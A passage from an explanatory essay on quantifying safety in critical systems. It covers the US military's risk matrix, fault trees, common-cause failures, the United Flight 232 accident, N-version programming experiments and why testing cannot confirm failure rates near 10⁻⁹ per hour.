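A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft costs $10 million, and one fault has a two-in-a-million chance of destroying it during its life. The loss is Catastrophic and its probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious. Its expected cost is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × $10 million, or $20. Another fault has a nine-in-1,000 chance of causing $90,000 of damage. That loss is Negligible and its probability is Occasional, so the risk is Low, but its expected cost is $810. Under revision D's example, an executive would have to consider the first risk, but the second might be considered only by the programme office, even though its expected cost is about 40 times as high.

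Most of this reversal comes from the width of the Remote row. If the department split the row at one in 10,000 and rated Catastrophic hazards below that probability as Medium, every Serious hazard would have an expected cost of at least $1,000 and every Low hazard would have less. Smaller reversals between neighbouring risk levels would remain. They are hard to avoid in any matrix, because a hazard near the top of one cell can have a higher expected cost than a hazard near the bottom of the next.

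Officials may have good reasons to give a rare but ruinous loss more weight than its expected cost. But the matrix also fails to distinguish one death from many. An accident that kills one mechanic and an accident that kills 200 passengers are both Catastrophic, so at equal probability they get the same risk level. Civil aviation at least puts a few deaths and the loss of an aircraft in different classes.

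As in civil aviation, the result also depends on how analysts divide up hazards. A Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 5 × 10⁻³ is Occasional, so its risk is High. If an analyst instead lists ten separate causes at 5 × 10⁻⁴ each, all ten are Remote and the matrix shows ten Serious risks. The aircraft is as dangerous as before, but there is no longer a High risk that must go to the most senior official. Revision D guarded against this by defining mishap probability as the combined probability of all the events and hazards that might create a specific mishap. Revision E defines it only as the likelihood of a mishap.

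The matrix is best defended as a way to sort hazards for attention, not to measure them. In revision D the Department of Defense described its risk values as a way to rank hazards and trigger action, such as a mandatory report to management. The revision also let managers separate hazards with the same value by their effect on the mission or by social, economic and political factors. The example in revision C was a small release of radioactive material that hurts nobody but does a programme great political damage. Programmes could also develop their own tables to suit their equipment.

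This is a good answer to the complaint that a row is too coarse, if the programme keeps its original estimates. An official with two Remote hazards can then look up which is 450 times as likely as the other. The same answer works less well for the complaint about reversals, because an official who sees only the hazards rated Serious or High will never compare them with a larger risk rated Low.

Neither revision D nor revision E justifies the boundaries with anything like the Concorde calculation. Revision D calls the probability levels "an arbitrary categorization", and describes the severity and risk categories the same way. This arbitrariness matters less than it would for a civil limit. If the department moved the top of Improbable from one in a million to one in 100,000, less senior officials could sign off on some hazards, but no design would become legal or illegal.

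Programmes that want a firm limit have to choose it themselves. Revision D offered a sample requirement that capped the rate of catastrophic accidents per operating hour for the whole system, but it left the number blank. Because such a limit covers the total, an analyst cannot meet it by splitting hazards into less probable ones.

Revision D also listed optional design rules that don't use probabilities. They prohibit designs in which a single component failure or human error could cause a Catastrophic or Critical accident. For safety-critical command and control functions, a design is acceptable if an accident would require at least three independent failures or errors, and it needs no further analysis once engineers have verified it.

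### Software

The department does not rate software on the same probability scale. In revision E, it says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Most software is specific to one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware.

Engineers instead ask how much control the software has and how bad an accident it could contribute to. The two answers determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work developers must do. The table shows the index for software that could contribute to a Catastrophic accident.

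| Control category | What the software does | Index | What developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
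| Influential | Gives operators information, but they need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | Nothing |

Developers must also do in-depth safety testing for indices 1 to 3. For index 4, which applies to less severe accidents, they need to do only safety testing.

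The same navigation program could fall into different categories on different vehicles. If it steers a missile that nobody can recall, it is "autonomous", and developers have to analyse its code. If it only suggests routes to a driver who can see the road, it might be "influential" or have "no safety impact". The code may contain the same faults in both cases, but the driver has a chance to notice a bad route before it does harm.

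If developers skip the required work, the department rates the incomplete work as a High risk at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare the risk for formal acceptance. This gives managers a reason to do the analysis, but the risk level reflects missing evidence, so a fault-free program at index 1 would be a High risk if nobody had examined its code. Completing every task gives confidence in the software but doesn't provide a failure rate.

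### Changes since 2012

The department issued Change 1 to revision E on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the change was meant to bring the protection of civilians into safety reviews of weapons. Reviewers might now consider, for example, whether operators can abort a missile's flight after launch. Hales lists no change to the probability levels.

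The department has also considered abandoning the standard, because US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical. A working group chartered in 2021 identified 31 possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a technical group had found 62 gaps in revision E by October 2024. If the department decided to keep the standard, the Air Force would prepare revision F in stages and then plan revision G. There is no sign that revision F had appeared by late 2026. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue page for an older edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), has a document history with no entry later than September 2023. The Department of the Air Force's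 *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites revision E for High risks.

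## Fault trees, independence and common-cause failures, 1970s to 1990s

A good flight-control computer might fail once in 30,000 hours, and no manufacturer builds one that fails only once in a billion. Manufacturers reach 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by designing the aircraft so that a catastrophe requires two or more pieces of equipment to fail on the same flight, and then multiplying the probabilities of those failures. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If they are not, a calculated 10⁻⁹ can be wrong by a factor of hundreds even when the figure for every part is correct.

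### Building a fault tree

Analysts often do this calculation with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of lesser failures that would cause it. For example, an imaginary aircraft has two identical channels that move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. Either channel can move them alone. Each has a computer, a power supply and a sensor, and needs all three to work.

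The analyst starts at the top with the unwanted event, "the pilots lose control of the elevators". This happens only if channel A and channel B both fail, so an AND gate joins the two channel failures to the top event. Channel A fails if its computer, its power supply or its sensor fails, so an OR gate joins these three failures to the failure of channel A. Channel B has an identical gate. The analyst can stop there, because failure rates are available for the parts.

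The analyst works from the bottom of the tree up. If the computer fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ on a one-hour flight, the power supply with probability 10⁻⁵ and the sensor with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, the analyst adds these at an OR gate and gets 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a channel. (Adding slightly overstates the answer, because it counts a flight twice if two parts fail on it.) The analyst then multiplies 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ by itself at the AND gate and gets 1.02 × 10⁻⁹. This is about the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, although every part fails thousands of times more often.

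A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has nine, because any of the three parts in channel A can fail together with any of the three in channel B.

| Cut set | How many | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both computers | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One computer and the other channel's power supply | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
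| Both power supplies | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One computer and the other channel's sensor | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One power supply and the other channel's sensor | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Both sensors | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

Designers can use the list to decide where to spend money. Computers appear in cut sets that make up 86 per cent of the total, so halving their failure rate would reduce the total by more than half, but a perfect sensor would reduce it by only 12 per cent. A real tree may have far more cut sets, and the exact formula for combining even 30 of them has over a billion terms. Analysts often add up the cut sets' probabilities instead. *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, on the mathematics website MathPages, explains that this sum can't be too low.

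If the designers save weight by running both channels from one power supply, the tree has a cut set with a single member. Its probability is 10⁻⁵, so the design misses its target by a factor of 10,000 and also breaks the rule against catastrophic single failures. A fault tree makes this kind of sharing obvious if the analyst knows about the connection and draws it.

### Exposure time

The FAA defines exposure time as the time between when an item is known to be working and when it will next be known to be working. In the tree above it was one hour, which assumes that both channels are in order at every take-off. On a ten-hour flight each channel would fail with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and both would fail with probability 10⁻⁷. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the same equipment is now ten times over the limit. (For a fault that matters only at landing, a longer flight has the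 opposite effect.)

*Regulating Risk*, on MathPages, shows that if a catastrophe needs n independent failures on one flight, its probability rises with the nth power of the flight's length. A fleet that flies a mixture of long and short routes therefore runs more risk than if every flight were of average length. For one fairly realistic mixture, the excess is 9 per cent when two failures are needed and 56 per cent when four are.

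Undetected failures change the result more. Suppose channel B is a standby whose failure gives no warning, and mechanics test it once every 1,000 one-hour flights. On an average flight, the chance that B has already failed is about 1.6 per cent. The chance that B has already failed and channel A fails during the flight is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the target, even though the parts and their failure rates are the same.

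If both items can fail unnoticed, multiplying their average probabilities of failure can understate the chance that both have failed. Suppose two fire extinguishers have the same failure rate, are tested together every 1,000 hours, and are each out of order 1.6 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of about 2.6 in 10,000 that both are out of order. The true figure is about 3.4 in 10,000 because, although neither extinguisher affects the other, both are most likely to be out of order just before a test.

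### The beta factor

Two channels may also fail together because one event disables both, such as a flood in the compartment that houses them. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and often represent it with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is roughly:

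βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table applies this to the two elevator channels.

| β | Both fail from a shared cause | Both fail separately | Total, as a multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 0.003% | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 33 |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 320 |
| 10% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,200 |

Even if only 1 failure in 100 has a shared cause, the design misses its target by a factor of about 320. Adding a third channel hardly helps, because it reduces the probability of separate failures from 10⁻⁹ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ but leaves a 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ probability that a shared cause disables all three channels. Better parts also help less than they would if failures were independent, as assumed in the fault tree. Halving p would divide the probability of separate failures by four but the probability of a shared failure only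 by two.

The shared term stays below 10⁻⁹ only if β is no more than about one in 32,000. To establish this from service records with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need to see about 96,000 channel failures, none of them shared. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 500 years to produce that many. Anyone who uses such a small β in a calculation is therefore relying on judgment about the design.

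The usual reason for setting β to zero is that hardware fails through wear and its parts wear out separately. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini regard this as an idealisation even for hardware, and write in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice.

Maintenance is an obvious way for the independence assumption to fail. If one mechanic services both channels on the same evening and fits the wrong seal to each, two failures that the tree treats as unrelated have a single cause. The tree omits the mechanic's errors, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify. Some airlines might reduce the risk by having different people work on each channel, but they may still follow the same faulty manual.

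### United Airlines Flight 232

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to power its flight controls. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures were independent, an aircraft would lose all three about once in a trillion flights. United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, lost all three at once on 19 July 1989. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, describes the accident in *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990).

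The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, a little over an hour out of Denver, when the crew heard a loud bang. The fan disk of the tail engine, a heavy wheel that carries the fan blades, had broken apart. The gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid quantity fell to zero. The crew deployed an air-driven generator to power a backup pump, but this did not restore hydraulic power. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* notes that all three hydraulic systems had equipment in the tail section. Flying debris had damaged all three.

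The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces. An off-duty instructor on board steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines, one in each hand, because the aircraft kept pulling to the right. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown. The crash killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and another passenger died of injuries a month later.

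The NTSB found that the disk broke because a fatigue crack had grown from a metallurgical defect. United's engine overhaul shop had missed the crack, and the NTSB blamed inspection and quality control procedures that took too little account of human limitations. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB also noted that the debris exceeded the protection built into the hydraulic systems. James Albright, in *Case Study United Airlines 232*, thinks the NTSB got the cause wrong by singling out maintenance, because an engine failure should never have disabled all three hydraulic systems. He blames the FAA's approach to certification. I think Albright is right about what turned an engine failure into a catastrophe, though the NTSB did list the design and certification of the hydraulic controls among its safety issues.

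Triple hydraulic systems had a good reputation in 1989, and the FAA's 1982 circular had accepted that some such designs did not need a probability calculation. The FAA now treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent of each other. By that definition, the loss of all three systems was one failure. However, the FAA covers engine bursts of this kind in separate rules and exempts them from the rule that contains the 10⁻⁹ limit. An aircraft could therefore meet the limit for every failure condition that rule covers and still be lost this way.

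### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicate channels give little protection against systematic failures if both run the same code. N-version programming was meant to solve this by having several teams write the same program separately from one specification. The computers run all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together form a highly reliable system.

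Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

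Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already survived several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs.

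But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times in the million. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 126 times.

| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program, written by another student about 3,000 miles away, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on about 0.3 inputs.

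About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students made these mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification.

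Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 7 in 10,000 for a single version and 4 in 100,000 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, so the shared faults made it more than 30 times higher.

### The objections

The experiment attracted years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They complained that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few for life-critical software, and that the six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

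Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own work. They pointed out that UCLA's published failure rates were much higher than theirs. The specification for UCLA's latest experiment ran to 64 pages, but it prescribed the algorithms, which they thought made the programs more alike. They also noted that one of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, yet made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

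The critics also objected to the definition of failure. A voter gives a wrong answer only if most versions make similar errors, so they did not want to count cases in which the versions were wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, which is safe because a train can stop, but an aircraft that loses a critical function in flight cannot.

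The best answer to the complaint about method was another experiment, led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA and reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, his group included one of the critics and used a development method close to the one UCLA favoured. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

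Correlated failures reduced reliability less this time. Groups of three programs failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, only about twice the rate expected if programs with the same average failure rate failed independently. The effect therefore varies a great deal between projects, and an engineer can't safely use one program's beta factor for another.

Knight and Leveson conceded that nobody had tested professional programmers, and they limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied. Even so, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from an analysis of the faults that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce correlated failures much.

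### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their programmers never influenced each other. Their explanation depends on the difficulty of each input, θ, which they define as the proportion of all potential programmers whose version of the program would fail on that input.

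For any one input, two programmers chosen at random both fail with probability θ², because they work independently. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all the inputs. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so:

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, not the 25 per cent given by multiplying the averages.

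The gap is much larger for rare failures. Suppose a typical program fails on one input in 10,000. If all inputs were equally hard, two programs would both fail on one in 100 million. Now suppose every programmer handles 999 inputs in 1,000 correctly, and a tenth of programmers get the remaining one wrong. The average failure rate is still one in 10,000, but two programs both fail on one input in 100,000, 1,000 times as often. The same formula applies to the two fire extinguishers, with the time since the last test in place of difficulty.

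Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they used invented examples. In one, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below 10⁻⁹. When difficulty varied across inputs in a way they considered plausible, reaching that rate took 17 versions. If there are inputs on which more than half of programmers would fail, adding versions eventually stops helping, because the majority vote becomes more likely to be wrong on those inputs. In an extreme case, a group of versions fails more often than a single version.

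The formula assumes that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. A project could instead have its teams use different methods, in the hope that inputs one team finds hard will be easy for another. In principle, the versions could then fail together even less often than independence predicts. This is a good reason to try different methods, but it doesn't give the project a probability to put in a fault tree.

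Airbus used diverse software in several of its airliners, though Littlewood and colleagues report that the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used different types of processor. Redundancy can help even when the software is identical, if the copies run slightly out of step. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's paired computers, which survived 82 per cent of software-caused failures this way, a useful result for a bank but one that still leaves a β of about 18 per cent.

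Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions. Language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. Lower cost doesn't remove the variance term, though, and versions written by one model may well fail on the same inputs. Stacked AI safeguards might have the same problem.

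### Looking for shared causes

Aircraft manufacturers supplement the fault tree with three kinds of search for causes that it leaves out. The searches are mostly qualitative.

In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one compartment at a time and look at what is installed next to what. A fault tree is organized by function, so it can show two hydraulic systems on separate branches even if their pipes run side by side. Engineers inspecting the compartment can see that the pipes are close together, and may also notice a water pipe above a computer or a cable where a mechanic is likely to step. Zonal analysis works well for problems of location, but it won't reveal that two computers in different compartments run the same faulty program.

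A particular-risk analysis starts with a specific event, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike, a fire or a broken engine disk, and traces everything the event could damage. For a disk, engineers work out where the fragments could go and mark every pipe and cable in their path. They can quantify some of this. For example, if a disk bursts once in ten million flight hours and one burst in 20 cuts all the hydraulic systems, the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the result depends on which fragments they assume. The hydraulic systems on Flight 232 had some protection from debris, but the actual debris exceeded it.

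In common-mode analysis, engineers return to the fault tree and examine each AND gate. They ask what could make the supposedly independent failures below it happen together, such as the same software, a bad batch of components, a shared specification, or a mechanic who works on both channels. Of these searches, only this one would be likely to catch the mechanic with the wrong seals. It also depends most on what the engineers think to ask, because a shared misunderstanding has no physical location and doesn't appear on a drawing.

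When a search finds a shared cause, designers can move a pipe, add a shield or use a different component, then add any remaining risk to the fault tree as a separate failure. This makes the aircraft safer, but they still don't know β. To calculate the contribution of the causes they missed, they would need to know how many there are and how often each occurs. If a search finds nothing, the design may have no shared causes, or nobody may have recognised them, and the probability calculated from the tree is 10⁻⁹ in both cases.

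The FAA partly compensates for this by requiring the manufacturer to treat failures as a single failure unless it can show that they are independent. The FAA also advises that redundancy is seldom adequate on its own. It recommends combining redundancy with measures such as physical separation, limits on the damage a failure can do, and safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", but it doesn't attach a probability to any of these.

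## Why testing cannot confirm very small failure rates, 1993 to the present

A fault tree leaves out any shared cause that nobody has thought of. Running the finished system for long enough and counting its failures would reveal the effect of every cause, recognised or not. This works well if the target is one failure in 1,000 hours, but at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a test on one unit would take hundreds of thousands of years.

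### The 3/T bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ, and engineers run it for T hours without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT is 3. A system with a rate above 3/T would therefore fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Statisticians call 3/T the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. (For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

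| Rate to confirm, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit running continuously | Time for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test and the engineers leave it unchanged, the test still gives a bound, but the bound rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T. Confirming 10⁻⁹ would then take 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion. If they fix the fault, they have a new system and strictly have to start the test again. The same arithmetic applies to a shutdown system or an AI model, with T counting demands or queries instead of hours.

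### Faster tests, bug fixes and redundancy

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways a developer might try to escape this limit. Their example was a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour missions, or once in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Reliably distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often would require waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

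Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, and a reliability-growth model predicts the failure rate after the last fix from the decline so far. Butler and Finelli applied one to published data on six programs. The first program initially failed on 98 per cent of inputs, but after a few fixes it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend over the first few bugs holds for all the later ones, which nobody could check without running the tests for that long.

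Redundancy does not shorten the testing, because engineers would have to show that the redundant versions of a program fail independently. If they do, engineers can measure each version's failure rate and multiply. Suppose three versions vote, each fails on one input in a million, and they process one input a second. The system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculated, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent. To show independence, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. Joint failures must be at least as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour for the system to meet that target, so measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

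A long test could easily mislead engineers into concluding that versions of a program fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of producing no joint failures. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's could disprove independence because the programs failed often enough to produce data, but no feasible experiment could confirm it for a system with a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

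Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that seldom have to act. If a system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, testing a system that just meets their target would take about 16 months on average to produce the first failure. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test cannot run through its working life much faster than real time. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which may take longer than producing it.

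### An even chance of surviving as long again

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, published the same year, Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem as someone deciding whether to trust a particular system would. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior (how plausible each failure rate seems before the test) and revises it using the results.

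Take an assessor with almost no prior opinion, who treats every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the assessor's probability that the system will survive another x hours is:

t ÷ (t + x)

If x equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. After a 10,000-hour test with no failures, the chance of no failure is 99.9 per cent over the next ten-hour flight, 10 per cent over one aircraft's life of 90,000 hours, and about one in 9,000 over the 90 million hours flown by a fleet.

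The 50 per cent chance depends on the prior. Another prior commonly used to represent ignorance gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance to 71 per cent. Even with this prior, an assessor who relies on the test alone needs a test much longer than the service life to be confident that no failures will occur in service.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their paper, say that the lowest failure rate anyone can claim depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. They deny having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which other writers have often attributed to them. Testing can confirm a modest target, as it did at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's software-based primary protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini (2022),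 in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that testers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the 3/T bound, 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

The target for Sizewell B's protection as a whole was much lower, at one failure in 10 million demands. The plant had a separate hard-wired system as well as the software, so the testers did not have to demonstrate the whole figure on one program. The proposed British version of the EPR, a later reactor design, had a target of one failure in a billion demands (10⁻⁹ per demand), which would take 3 billion demands without a failure to confirm directly.

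### What a clean test takes for granted

These calculations assume that the test inputs occur in about the same proportions as inputs in service. This is hard to arrange because engineers may not know everything that affects the system. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which experimenters jammed GPS signals around a ship in the North Sea. The ship's radar stopped working because a small component inside it relied on GPS for timing. The manufacturer had believed that the radar did not use GPS. Years of testing with a normal GPS signal would not have revealed the problem.

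The system must also stay the same. If an airline installs new software every year, the hours flown on last year's version count only if engineers can show that the changes don't matter. Showing this requires a judgment about the design, so the resulting bound no longer comes from testing alone.

Finally, testing can only measure a failure rate if failures are detected. Fast computers now make enormous simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that doubts about the test equipment matter more in such tests. A program called an oracle checks whether each answer is correct. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle's programmers misread the specification in the same way as the software's programmers. If they did, the oracle would accept the resulting wrong answers, so another billion clean runs would not reduce that 1 per cent chance.

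### Levels without rates

The FAA had left software out of the probability calculation since 1982 and relied on DO-178's development methods. Developers give software one of five levels based on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. They must then meet that level's objectives, which cover planning, requirements, code, testing and records. At level C, for example, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

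This is development assurance, meaning evidence from a disciplined design process. The current version, DO-178C (2011), states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A safety analyst therefore can't use a program's level A status to justify entering 10⁻⁹ as its failure rate in a fault tree.

The case for this policy starts from Butler and Finelli's result. If nobody can confirm a very small failure rate, asking for one encourages manufacturers to invent a number, while a regulator can at least check whether they reviewed the requirements and ran the tests. The policy also has a good record. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), and wrote that in nearly 30 years no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to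 DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

That claim excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered weight. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the same category. The distinction helps engineers decide which stage of development to improve, but it makes the record of software-controlled functions look better than it was.

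Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has shown what failure rate any DO-178 level delivers. Level A software may well be more reliable than level C software, but there is no published figure for how much. In 2011 they complained that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chance of success, even though industry had had decades to collect it. In their 2022 letter, they argue that even if most existing systems had achieved 10⁻⁹, a supporter of DO-178 would still have to link this success to DO-178 and estimate the probability that the next aircraft type would achieve it too.

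Even if investigators established that 50 independently developed systems had all met the target, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next one misses it would be about 6 per cent. The evidence for established aircraft is better because they have flown so much. According to a 2015 mailing-list message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, hundreds of millions of flight hours suggest a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for critical computer systems like those of the A320. But regulators had to certify the aircraft before it had flown any of those hours.

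### Credit for the chance that a program is perfect

Good development practice can still help assessors estimate a probability, if they use it as evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that reviews and proofs are evidence of perfection rather than of a particular low failure rate, because they are meant to prevent or remove every bug. A perfect program will not fail however long it is in service, so a good chance of perfection is useful even if nobody can estimate how often the program would fail if it were imperfect.

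Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate with such partial beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed conservative claims of this kind. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, but claims nothing about the other 1 per cent. In the worst case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system fails on every demand, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about one in 100, almost all of it due to the 1 per cent doubt.

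Now suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program is perfect and has no view on its failure rate if it isn't. The program runs for t hours without failing. If an imperfect program has rate λ, the probability that this one fails during the next t hours is:

0.1 × e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt))

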